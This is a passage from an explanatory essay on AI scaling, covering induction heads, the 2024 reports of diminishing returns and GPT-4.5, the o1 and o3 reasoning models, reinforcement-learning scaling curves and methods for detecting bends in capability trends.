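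A sudden internal change also does not require a new way of building or training models. Olsson and colleagues looked for scheduled changes in the learning rate, warmup or weight decay that coincided with the appearance of induction heads, and found none. Nanda's network likewise switched from memorising answers to using a general algorithm while its training method stayed the same.

The timing of such a change affects whether it also appears as a jump between models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that induction heads form very early in training regardless of model size, as long as the model has at least two layers and multiple heads. Comparing fully trained models would usually miss this transition, because all of them would already have gone through it. In the quantization model, by contrast, a larger network can learn skills that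 a smaller one has no room for, so a task that depends on one such skill would show a jump in performance as size increases.

Researchers can predict the timing of these changes in some very simple settings. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that the time before an induction head appeared grew with the square of the input length, so doubling the length would roughly quadruple the time. The paper derives this for a minimal artificial task and a modified transformer, which is very different from forecasting when a language model will acquire an unknown ability.

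### Evidence from larger language models

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways during training and found frequent breakthroughs that the average loss concealed, both in synthetic arithmetic and in English text. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports the first confirmed cases of "local grokking" in the pretraining of a large language model, in which learning can proceed very differently on different parts of the data. Neither finding shows that large models learn everything in sudden steps.

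Induction heads turned out to play a smaller role in larger models than Olsson and colleagues had suggested. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with function vector heads, which encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and removed each kind of head while keeping the strongest heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing function vector heads considerably hurt the ability to learn a task from examples, while removing induction heads hurt it about as little as removing random heads.

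Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. Olsson and colleagues had used the difference in loss between early and late tokens. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The results also depend on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but still beat chance.

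Yin and Steinhardt also found that some function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, and they speculate that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one. The two kinds of head were about equally important for learning from examples in the smallest model, but the difference in their importance grew with model size. All 12 models were transformers trained to predict the next token, yet a researcher who studied only the smallest would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger ones.

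## GPT-4.5 and the 2024 reports of diminishing returns

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that new large models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were improving less than the companies had hoped. Some sceptics concluded that scaling had reached its limit. OpenAI released its model, code-named Orion, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so outsiders could compare at least one of the reports with a finished product.

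### What insiders told reporters

Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati broke the story in The Information, a technology news site. In passages quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, they wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the company's last flagship model. Employees who had used or tested Orion said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. One said it was better at language tasks but might not be better at coding.

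Bloomberg followed within days, in an article that TechCentral republished. Two people said Orion had missed OpenAI's desired performance after an initial round of training ended in September, and that it was so far a smaller step than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Three people said the next version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Two people described difficulties with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, and one of them said the model beat the older version by less than it should have, given its size and cost. The Reuters article *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) cited three sources on delays and disappointing results at major companies trying to outdo GPT-4.

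All these sources were anonymous, and the reporters may have spoken to some of the same people. The expectations also varied, and none was a forecast from a scaling law. Altman had hoped for a much better product, the source on Claude was judging value for money, and others were comparing Orion with earlier jumps between models.

According to Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024), Orion reached GPT-4's level after 20 per cent of its training, so the other 80 per cent was unlikely to add much. (*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, another summary of the reports, puts the figure at a quarter.) The inference is doubtful. If the whole run used ten times GPT-4's compute, the first fifth used twice GPT-4's compute, so matching GPT-4 by then would be unremarkable. Under the 2020 exponent of 0.05, that doubling lowers the loss by about 3 per cent and the remaining fivefold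 increase lowers it by another 8 per cent, so most of the gain would come after the first fifth of training.

### "Plateaued" and "no wall"

The best-known statement in the reports came from Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI earlier that year to found a rival, Safe Superintelligence. Hu and Tong paraphrased him as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. They quoted him as calling the 2010s "the age of scaling" and saying that the field was back in an age of "wonder and discovery", and that scaling the right thing mattered more than ever. He gave no figures, and he had a commercial interest in the claim because his company was working on an alternative to scaling up pretraining.

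Altman replied on X, "There is no wall." Platformer observed that this denied what people inferred from the reports more than any particular claim in them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more careful, saying on a podcast that scaling laws were empirical regularities rather than laws of the universe, and that he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain. Amodei also had a financial interest, since Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars.

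The research firm SemiAnalysis published a more detailed rebuttal, *Scaling Laws*, in December 2024. It dismissed the reports as noisy leaks and said that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and "scaled appropriately". According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic did not release the model because it was more useful for generating training data and judging answers, which improved the smaller and cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This account contradicts Bloomberg's source on how well Opus performed, but agrees that the model was expensive for what it offered. SemiAnalysis gave no loss curve or test scores for Opus, so outsiders could not tell which account was right.

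The evidence on Google was no clearer. Days after the reports, an experimental Gemini model topped a closely watched leaderboard, but it may not have been the model Bloomberg's sources were describing.

### What GPT-4.5 could do

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, calling it the company's largest and best model for chat. The table gives percentage scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-4o was the company's main chat model at the time. o3-mini was a much cheaper reasoning model, which OpenAI had trained through reinforcement learning (trial and error) to write out long chains of thought before answering.

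| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

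GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, including both coding tests, although Orion's coding had been a particular worry in November. OpenAI had spent months on further training since then. The largest gains were in factual knowledge, science and maths. But o3-mini did far better in maths and on one of the coding tests, and this comparison shaped the model's reception.

OpenAI (2025) wrote in its system card, the safety report published with the model, that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and did worse than the company's reasoning models on most tests for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reported that the company deleted the first remark within hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested an earlier version of the model and estimated its time horizon at about 30 minutes for a 50 per cent success rate. The model's results fell between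 those of GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

GPT-4.5 also resembled GPT-4o in many safety tests. On StrongReject, which measures resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, GPT-4.5 scored 0.34, GPT-4o scored 0.37 and o1 scored 0.87. A much larger pretraining run changed the score on this test less than training a model to reason did.

GPT-4.5's price was also a disappointment. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) lists it at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued since April 2024 that language models were reaching diminishing returns, called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger" because it showed no clear improvement across the board.

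### How much compute GPT-4.5 used

OpenAI has been vague about how much compute it used to pretrain GPT-4.5, though most discussion assumes it was ten times as much as for GPT-4. Axios reported that OpenAI declined to give details of the model's size or computing resources when it was released. The system card mentions a more than tenfold improvement on GPT-4's "computational efficiency", which is different from the amount of compute used, because a more efficient method gets the same result from less compute.

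Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that GPT-4.5 was at the "next order of magnitude". According to The Decoder's account of his remarks in *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, this covers computing power and efficiency gains. If it combines the two, raw compute could have grown less than tenfold. Tenfold is still the most useful figure for working out what people should have expected.

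### What ten times the compute should buy

Under the 2020 law, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, for example from 2.00 to 1.78. That would raise the geometric mean probability the model gives to the correct next token from 13.5 to 16.8 per cent.

The answer changes a lot if the law has a floor. The table below also uses Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla formula. The starting point is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an outside estimate of GPT-4's pretraining compute from tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*.

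| Increase in compute | Fall in loss, 2020 law | Fall in loss, refitted Chinchilla law | Fall in reducible loss, refitted Chinchilla law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% | 1.4% | 34% |
| 100 times | 21% | 2.4% | 56% |

The refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.90 for a model of GPT-4's scale, so further scaling could lower the loss by at most 0.08 before it reached the floor of 1.82. These figures are illustrative, because both laws were fitted to much smaller models and different text. But neither law predicts a large drop in loss from ten times the compute or shows how that drop would affect test scores.

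People had still expected something dramatic. OpenAI staff later explained that each whole number in the GPT series meant roughly a hundredfold increase, according to quotations collected in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*. Employees who compared Orion with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were therefore probably comparing a tenfold increase with a hundredfold one. Under the 2020 law, the smaller increase should lower the loss by about half as much.

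The apparent size of the gain also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. tmychow blames much of the disappointment on the many models OpenAI had released since GPT-4, which had already delivered part of the improvement. On GPQA, GPT-4.5 scored 18 percentage points higher than GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis gives a score of 39 per cent for GPT-4 with a search tool, which would make the gain over GPT-4 about 32 points, though this figure is approximate because the test conditions differed. Users in 2025 were comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and seldom with the original GPT-4.

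### Whether the law failed

No one has produced evidence that GPT-4.5's final loss was clearly higher than OpenAI's smaller runs had predicted. Chen said that OpenAI makes rigorous projections from all its earlier models and that GPT-4.5 matched them. In a video about the training run, released in April 2025, a team member described predictable test loss as a defining characteristic of the GPT series and said that lower loss brings greater intelligence in ways that are hard to pin down. Lockwood, who transcribed these remarks, nevertheless calls GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws" because few people cared about the model and Altman soon stopped talking about the imminent arrival of superintelligence. Both reasons concern the model's reception, which can be poor even when the loss forecast is accurate.

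OpenAI's statements are weaker evidence here than they were for GPT-4, when the company published the fitted curve along with the final loss. It released no such curve with GPT-4.5, and its November 2026 loss series is organized by date rather than compute.

tmychow fitted the relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores for eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and which Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the scores this trend predicted for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. This is some outside evidence against a severe failure, but it assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, and it compares finished models from two companies whose data and later training differed. Better training after pretraining could have hidden a modest shortfall.

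The evidence that expectations were wrong is much stronger. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had intended Orion to be GPT-5 but changed its mind because the model never showed a big enough improvement. Under the company's numbering convention, a tenfold increase was too small to justify that name. Chen's explanation, that the model performed as a GPT-4.5 should, is consistent with the convention, but he gave it only after the results were in. The forecast on record from before the release is Altman's remark to staff in May 2024, which several people who tested the model considered too optimistic.

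### Whether data ran short

Two of Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a lack of code to train on. OpenAI also tried pretraining on synthetic data, meaning text generated by other models, but anonymous employees said this made Orion too similar to those models, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*. A member of the training team partly confirmed these accounts in the April video, saying that work up to GPT-4 had been limited mainly by compute, whereas from GPT-4.5 onwards some of it was "much more data bound". The team expected to make up for this with a series of improvements in data efficiency of 10 or 20 per cent each.

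The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much a shortage of text would have lowered the return on compute. Suppose OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with the best balance of parameters and text, then found no new text and used ten times the compute to train a larger model on the same text. The reducible loss would still have fallen by 28 per cent, compared with 34 per cent if the text had grown too. A second tenfold increase in compute on the same text would have lowered it by a further 18 per cent.

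By this calculation, a general data shortage would barely have raised GPT-4.5's loss, though it would have been a good reason to worry about the next model. But if code had run out while prose remained plentiful, the model would have coded worse than expected even though its average loss looked fine. A shortage of code fits what Bloomberg's sources said better than a general shortage does.

### Engineering and cost

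The run was unusually difficult. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in the video that no single computing cluster was large enough, so the company had to use more than one, and that GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what its systems could manage. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of automated notes on the video, records that the project took about two years and nearly all of OpenAI's effort. It also lists a rare bug in PyTorch, the software library OpenAI used, that caused several seemingly unrelated faults. Chen played down the difficulties, saying that OpenAI had also stopped and restarted its runs for earlier models.

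These problems explain the delay better than they do the scores. An unnoticed fault can make a model worse, but the team described finding the faults and said that some changes made during the run helped more than expected.

Cost explains more of what the companies did next. GPT-4.5 was expensive to run. OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep the model available to developers in the long term, and about six weeks later it announced that it would withdraw their access. Reasoning training was a cheaper way to improve models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training let a company cut pretraining compute to roughly a tenth without losing performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could match a model that had cost $200 million to pretrain.

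The exact saving depends on the test, and Epoch AI estimated it from limited data. Even a much smaller saving would have given OpenAI a good reason to stop enlarging its models for a while, whether or not the loss law still held. Epoch AI also points to time pressure. Rivals were ahead in coding, and applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments than OpenAI had time or compute for.

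### How the forecasts fared

Marcus was right that GPT-4.5 was a poor product for its price, and OpenAI's own decisions support this. But the forecast of diminishing returns for AI in general did badly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, probably with less training compute. Several measures of capability have risen faster since 2024 than before.

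This progress supports Altman's claim that there was no wall, but it is weak evidence about pretraining, because much of it came from reasoning models. Chen had called GPT-4.5 "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm", yet OpenAI's next flagship probably came from a smaller training run. Across the industry, Epoch AI found that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more, but did not clearly outperform the best models from other companies. So for most of 2025, neither side's view of much larger pretraining runs was properly tested.

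Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* took a position between the two when the model was released. It treated the model as evidence that scaling still worked, but that scaling up pretraining alone would not bring breakthroughs as large as the earlier ones. tmychow expected companies to return to larger pretraining runs eventually, because a more capable base model needs fewer reasoning tokens to reach an answer, which makes it cheaper to use on hard problems. Epoch AI likewise predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Raschka concluded from the November 2026 loss figures that pretraining is still not plateauing, which supports this view over the stronger readings of Sutskever's remark.

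In 2024 Sutskever put the age of scaling in the 2010s, but he later placed it between 2020 and 2025, followed by a return to research. The later dates cover the period from the first scaling laws to GPT-4.5. His later claim is about which recipe will produce the next large advance, and he could be right even if the loss law never fails, since a company can decide that the predicted gains are no longer worth the money.

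## The jump in reasoning with o1 and o3

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, two months before the press reports that larger pretraining runs were disappointing. o1 scored several times as high as GPT-4o on competition mathematics. o1's successor, o3, made a similar gain on a set of puzzles that earlier GPT models had almost entirely failed. Scaling laws for pretraining loss don't cover these gains, which came mainly from training after pretraining and from longer answers.

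### How ability can rise without a lower loss

A base model can often solve problems that it usually gets wrong. If it solves a maths problem in one attempt out of ten, it already has a way of reaching the answer but rarely uses it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make solutions like the correct ones more likely. This works best when a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem that has a known result or code that has to pass tests.

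GRPO, an algorithm on which many open projects build, gives each solution a weight:

weight = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

The method calculates the mean and standard deviation of the rewards across all solutions to the same problem. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If four attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally.

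The model can also learn to write longer chains of thought. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one failed. This takes more tokens, and therefore more computation, for each answer.

A model can get better at reasoning without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Applying reinforcement learning to an existing base model leaves the pretraining loss unchanged, because that loss is measured before the extra training. The extra training can also take little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took 3.75 per cent as much compute as pretraining for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

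### o1's results and its two curves

The table gives OpenAI's percentage scores for GPT-4o and o1 in maths (AIME and MATH), science (GPQA Diamond) and exam questions (MMLU).

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer | 9.3 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4 | 83.3 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 | 77.3 |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 90.8 |

The text of the o1 announcement gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12 per cent. o1's gains over GPT-4o were very uneven. On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge and where GPT-4o already did well, o1 gained less than three points. On some ordinary writing tasks, people comparing answers did not prefer o1-preview, an early version, to GPT-4o.

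OpenAI generally tested o1 with the most computation available per answer, so the comparison with GPT-4o is not at equal compute. But giving GPT-4o more attempts would not have closed the gap. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised its AIME score by only four points. Most of its attempts failed, and choosing the most common answer doesn't help much when the right one is rare.

OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer. Both had logarithmic horizontal axes, and accuracy rose roughly in a straight line on each. Those axes originally had no numbers, but a later version showed that each covered about a hundredfold increase in compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reads the training curve as rising from about 33 to 66 per cent and the answering curve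 from about 20 to 80 per cent.

These curves make the jump look less abrupt. The public saw nothing between GPT-4o and o1, but o1 improved gradually during training. However, OpenAI published the curves together with the result, so they did not predict the jump in advance. The curve for compute spent on answering was also a new kind of scaling law. *o1 a technical primer* says that the original scaling laws were about using more training compute to get better predictions, while the new ones are about using more compute when answering to get better decisions.

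### o3 and the ARC puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. François Chollet introduced the test in 2019 to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. Even o1 scored only modestly.

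In December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet co-founded to run the test, tried a preview version of o3 on 100 puzzles that were not public. The results, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), were:

| Setting | Samples per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Higher compute (about 172 times as much) | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

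The costs are estimates, which ARC Prize has revised based on the price of a later product. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5. At both settings, o3 generated about 56,000 tokens per sample.

Chollet called the result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" and argued that nobody could have achieved it by putting more compute into GPT-4. He thought o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, probably with another model judging them, but acknowledged that this was speculation. His conclusion that "architecture is everything" seems to refer to the whole system, because he had no evidence that the neural network had a new design.

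Most of the jump from GPT-4o came with just six samples, so the heavy use of compute is a weaker objection than it seems. Using 1,024 samples was very expensive but added only 12 points to the score, or about five points for every tenfold increase in compute. Even six samples, however, used far more tokens than an ordinary chatbot answer.

The training data is a bigger problem. OpenAI had trained the preview model on 75 per cent of the test's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The scoring puzzles were different, so o3 could not simply have memorised the answers, but practice with the format and common rules may have helped a lot. Specialised programs could also do well on ARC-AGI-1 without a general advance in reasoning. A large combination of competition entries, each using little compute, scored 81 per cent on another private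 set.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 provides a partial check. It was a different model, adapted for chat and able to process images, and OpenAI had not trained it directly on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41 per cent at its low setting and 53 per cent at its medium setting. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a meaningful score. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored below 3 per cent at both the low and medium settings.

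Too much changed between the two versions to tell how much of the difference came from the training puzzles. But 53 per cent is about ten times GPT-4o's score, so the break on ARC-AGI-1 was real, even though December's headline figures overstated what OpenAI's product could do.

### A curve for reinforcement learning

The break from the earlier scaling trend may have started a new one. When OpenAI launched o3, it reported that performance improved with more compute in reinforcement learning, following the same trend it had seen in pretraining. OpenAI (2025) had increased both training compute and the amount of reasoning the model does when answering by another factor of ten, and still saw clear gains, but it did not publish an equation for the trend.

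Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta during the project, did. They proposed an S-shaped curve for the share of problems a model solves:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after compute C, and R₀ is the success rate before training. A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. The curve applies to a single model and a fixed set of training problems.

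The main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to results up to 50,000 hours, leaving out about the first 1,500, and extended it to the end of the run. The fitted curve put the ceiling on the success rate at 0.645, and the actual rate levelled off near 0.65. Judging by three smaller runs, the margin of error for the ceiling was about 0.02. A power law fitted to the same results predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem.

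This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can be predictable. But the forecast covered only a doubling of compute within one run, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The difference matters because the early part of an S-curve contains little information about its ceiling. The table shows two invented runs that both start at 0.20 with B = 1 but have different ceilings and midpoints.

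| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.65, midpoint 4,000 hours | Ceiling 0.80, midpoint 5,300 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.241 | 0.242 |
| 1,000 | 0.290 | 0.295 |
| 4,000 | 0.425 | 0.458 |
| 16,000 | 0.560 | 0.651 |
| 64,000 | 0.624 | 0.754 |

After 1,000 hours, ordinary noise could hide the difference, yet the second run ends up 13 points ahead.

The ceiling also depends on details of the method. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model had a higher ceiling and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. A company that reaches a plateau may therefore have found the limit of its current set-up rather than of reinforcement learning itself.

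All these fits used held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, performance on other tests stagnated while the score on the held-out problems kept rising, so a good fit doesn't guarantee broader improvement. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the reliability of such forecasts varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

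Predictability also depended on the measure when Google DeepMind researchers studied scaling outside language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two computer games. The average game score was hard to extrapolate, but an Elo rating, based on which of two agents did better on the same levels, rose steadily by 220 to 240 points with every tenfold increase in compute. The forecasts remained accurate for increases of up to a hundredfold. In one game, however, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws need not exist for every reinforcement learning task.

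### Ord's argument that the gains are expensive

Ord accepts that reinforcement learning scales, but argues it scales badly. On OpenAI's graphs, a hundredfold increase in the compute used for answering takes the AIME score from 20 to 80 per cent. The curve for training compute is half as steep, so the same gain should take a ten-thousandfold increase. A later graph that includes o3 is roughly consistent with this, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a ten-thousandfold increase.

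He compares this with the roughly hundredfold increases in pretraining compute between whole-number GPT models. Earlier research suggests that matching such a jump through longer answers would take about a thousand times as much compute for answering. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as longer answers do, the same jump would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

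Companies could still make rapid progress because they started with so little reinforcement learning. If it adds 1 per cent to the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9 per cent. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord cites a chart from xAI suggesting its Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. In November 2025, he expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before cheap gains ran out.

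The accounting is sound, since no company can keep multiplying a large part of its budget by ten. The millionfold figure is much less certain, and Ord calls it an educated guess. It combines slopes read off graphs for one maths competition with older estimates from other settings. It also assumes that the exchange rates stay fixed. Khatri's experiments show that better methods can raise both the ceiling and the efficiency of training.

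Better base models can also gain more from reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted the final score well. Models pretrained on more games also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in maths.

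In these experiments, the new regularity builds on the old one, since lower pretraining loss gives reinforcement learning a better starting point and more pretraining makes it more effective. As the compute budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning in a chess model with 20 million parameters rose from 5 to 32 per cent. The models are tiny by frontier standards, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems.

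### Old strategies or new ones

Reinforcement learning might teach a model new ways to reason, or it might only make the model use its existing ones more reliably. A common test compares the share of problems a model solves in one attempt with the share it solves at least once in many attempts. Cheng and colleagues often found that training raised the single-attempt share but lowered the many-attempt share below the base model's.

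For example, suppose a base model has a 30 per cent chance of solving one problem and a 1 per cent chance of solving another. It averages 15.5 per cent on a single attempt, but with 1,024 attempts it almost certainly solves both. If training raises the first chance to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero, the single-attempt average rises to 45 per cent, but the model can now solve only the first problem, however often it tries.

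The opposite also happens. On a planning task called BoxNet, maths training raised the success rate of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt, and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that even this kind of improvement does not require new strategies. In their simplified model, training keeps the strategies that the training problems favour and leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. If a base model uses three strategies 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, and training favours the last two, it ends up using those 60 and 40 per cent of the time. The model then does better on problems that need either of those two, but can no longer solve problems that need the first.

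They also compared solutions to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts. Those strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 attempts about 44 per cent of the time.

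The chess experiments give somewhat stronger evidence of discovery. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes made the model play correct moves that had previously had almost no probability, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Whether or not the ability counts as new, a model that usually finds the right move is much more useful than one that almost never does.

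### Which kind of paradigm shift this was

Developers changed the training recipe by adding large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and they began to use much more compute on each answer. As a result, some findings about earlier models stopped applying. For example, GPT-4o scored low on StrongReject, but reasoning models did not. OpenAI attributes this partly to teaching them to reason about the company's safety rules.

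There is much less evidence of a new kind of network. OpenAI's announcements don't name the base models behind o1 and o3, so outsiders can't rule out that better base models contributed. But Khatri's and Cheng's experiments produced large gains in reasoning from ordinary transformers whose pretraining was already finished, so this kind of jump doesn't require a new architecture or a better base model. The experiments don't settle whether the internal algorithm changed, because a model can solve far more problems by choosing better among procedures it already had.

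It is harder to infer a lasting change in the rate of progress from o1 and o3. Part of their advantage came from reinforcement learning, on which companies had previously spent very little, so OpenAI could use ten times as much compute for it in o3 as in o1 without raising total training cost by a similar factor. This growth has to slow when reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget, unless the methods keep getting more efficient.

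## The faster capability trend since 2024

Establishing a faster trend takes a long series of models measured on one scale, not just one or two strong models such as o1 and o3. Two such series, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons, show capability rising faster since 2024 than before. A third, from Anthropic's internal data, shows the company's progress roughly doubling in speed after October 2025. Anthropic now says its research has met a threshold for acceleration caused by AI.

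### Finding a bend in a trend

A straight line assumes a constant rate of progress:

y = a + b·t

Here y is the score, t is the release date and b is the gain per year. Two joined lines allow the rate to change once:

y = a + b·t + d·max(t − τ, 0)

The yearly gain is b before the breakpoint date τ and b + d after it. The invented scores below rise by 8 points a year for two years and then by 15 points a year.

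| Year | Score | Best single line | Score minus line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 97.2 | +2.8 |
| 1 | 108 | 108.7 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 116 | 120.2 | −4.2 |
| 3 | 131 | 131.7 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 146 | 143.2 | +2.8 |

The single line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, which is the usual sign of a bend. Two lines joined at year 2 fit exactly.

Real scores scatter widely, and two joined lines nearly always fit them better than a single line, even if the rate never changed, because the joined lines have two extra constants. Standard statistical tests allow for extra constants but assume that the analyst chose τ before seeing the data. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the best one has many chances to mistake noise for a bend. Ten independent tests, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, have a 40 per cent risk of at least one false alarm. Tests of neighbouring dates share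 most of their data, so the true risk is lower than 40 per cent but still well above 5 per cent.

An analyst can avoid this by fixing the date in advance, or by running the same search on thousands of artificial series that have no bend and counting how often it finds one. Another check is to hide some of the data and see which curve better predicts the hidden part. Epoch AI did this for four measures of capability, using data from 2023 onwards. Three showed strong evidence of faster progress: Epoch's own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of maths tests. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. This suggests that reasoning training caused the faster progress, but reasoning models are also newer, so the comparison is partly between new and old models.

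### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks make poor long-term records because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines nearly 40 of them, according to Epoch AI. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s·(C − D)))

The constant s sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A program chooses the values for all models and benchmarks together, so that the formula matches the known scores as closely as possible. With s = 1, an easy test of difficulty 0 and a hard one of difficulty 3 would give these results:

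| Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |

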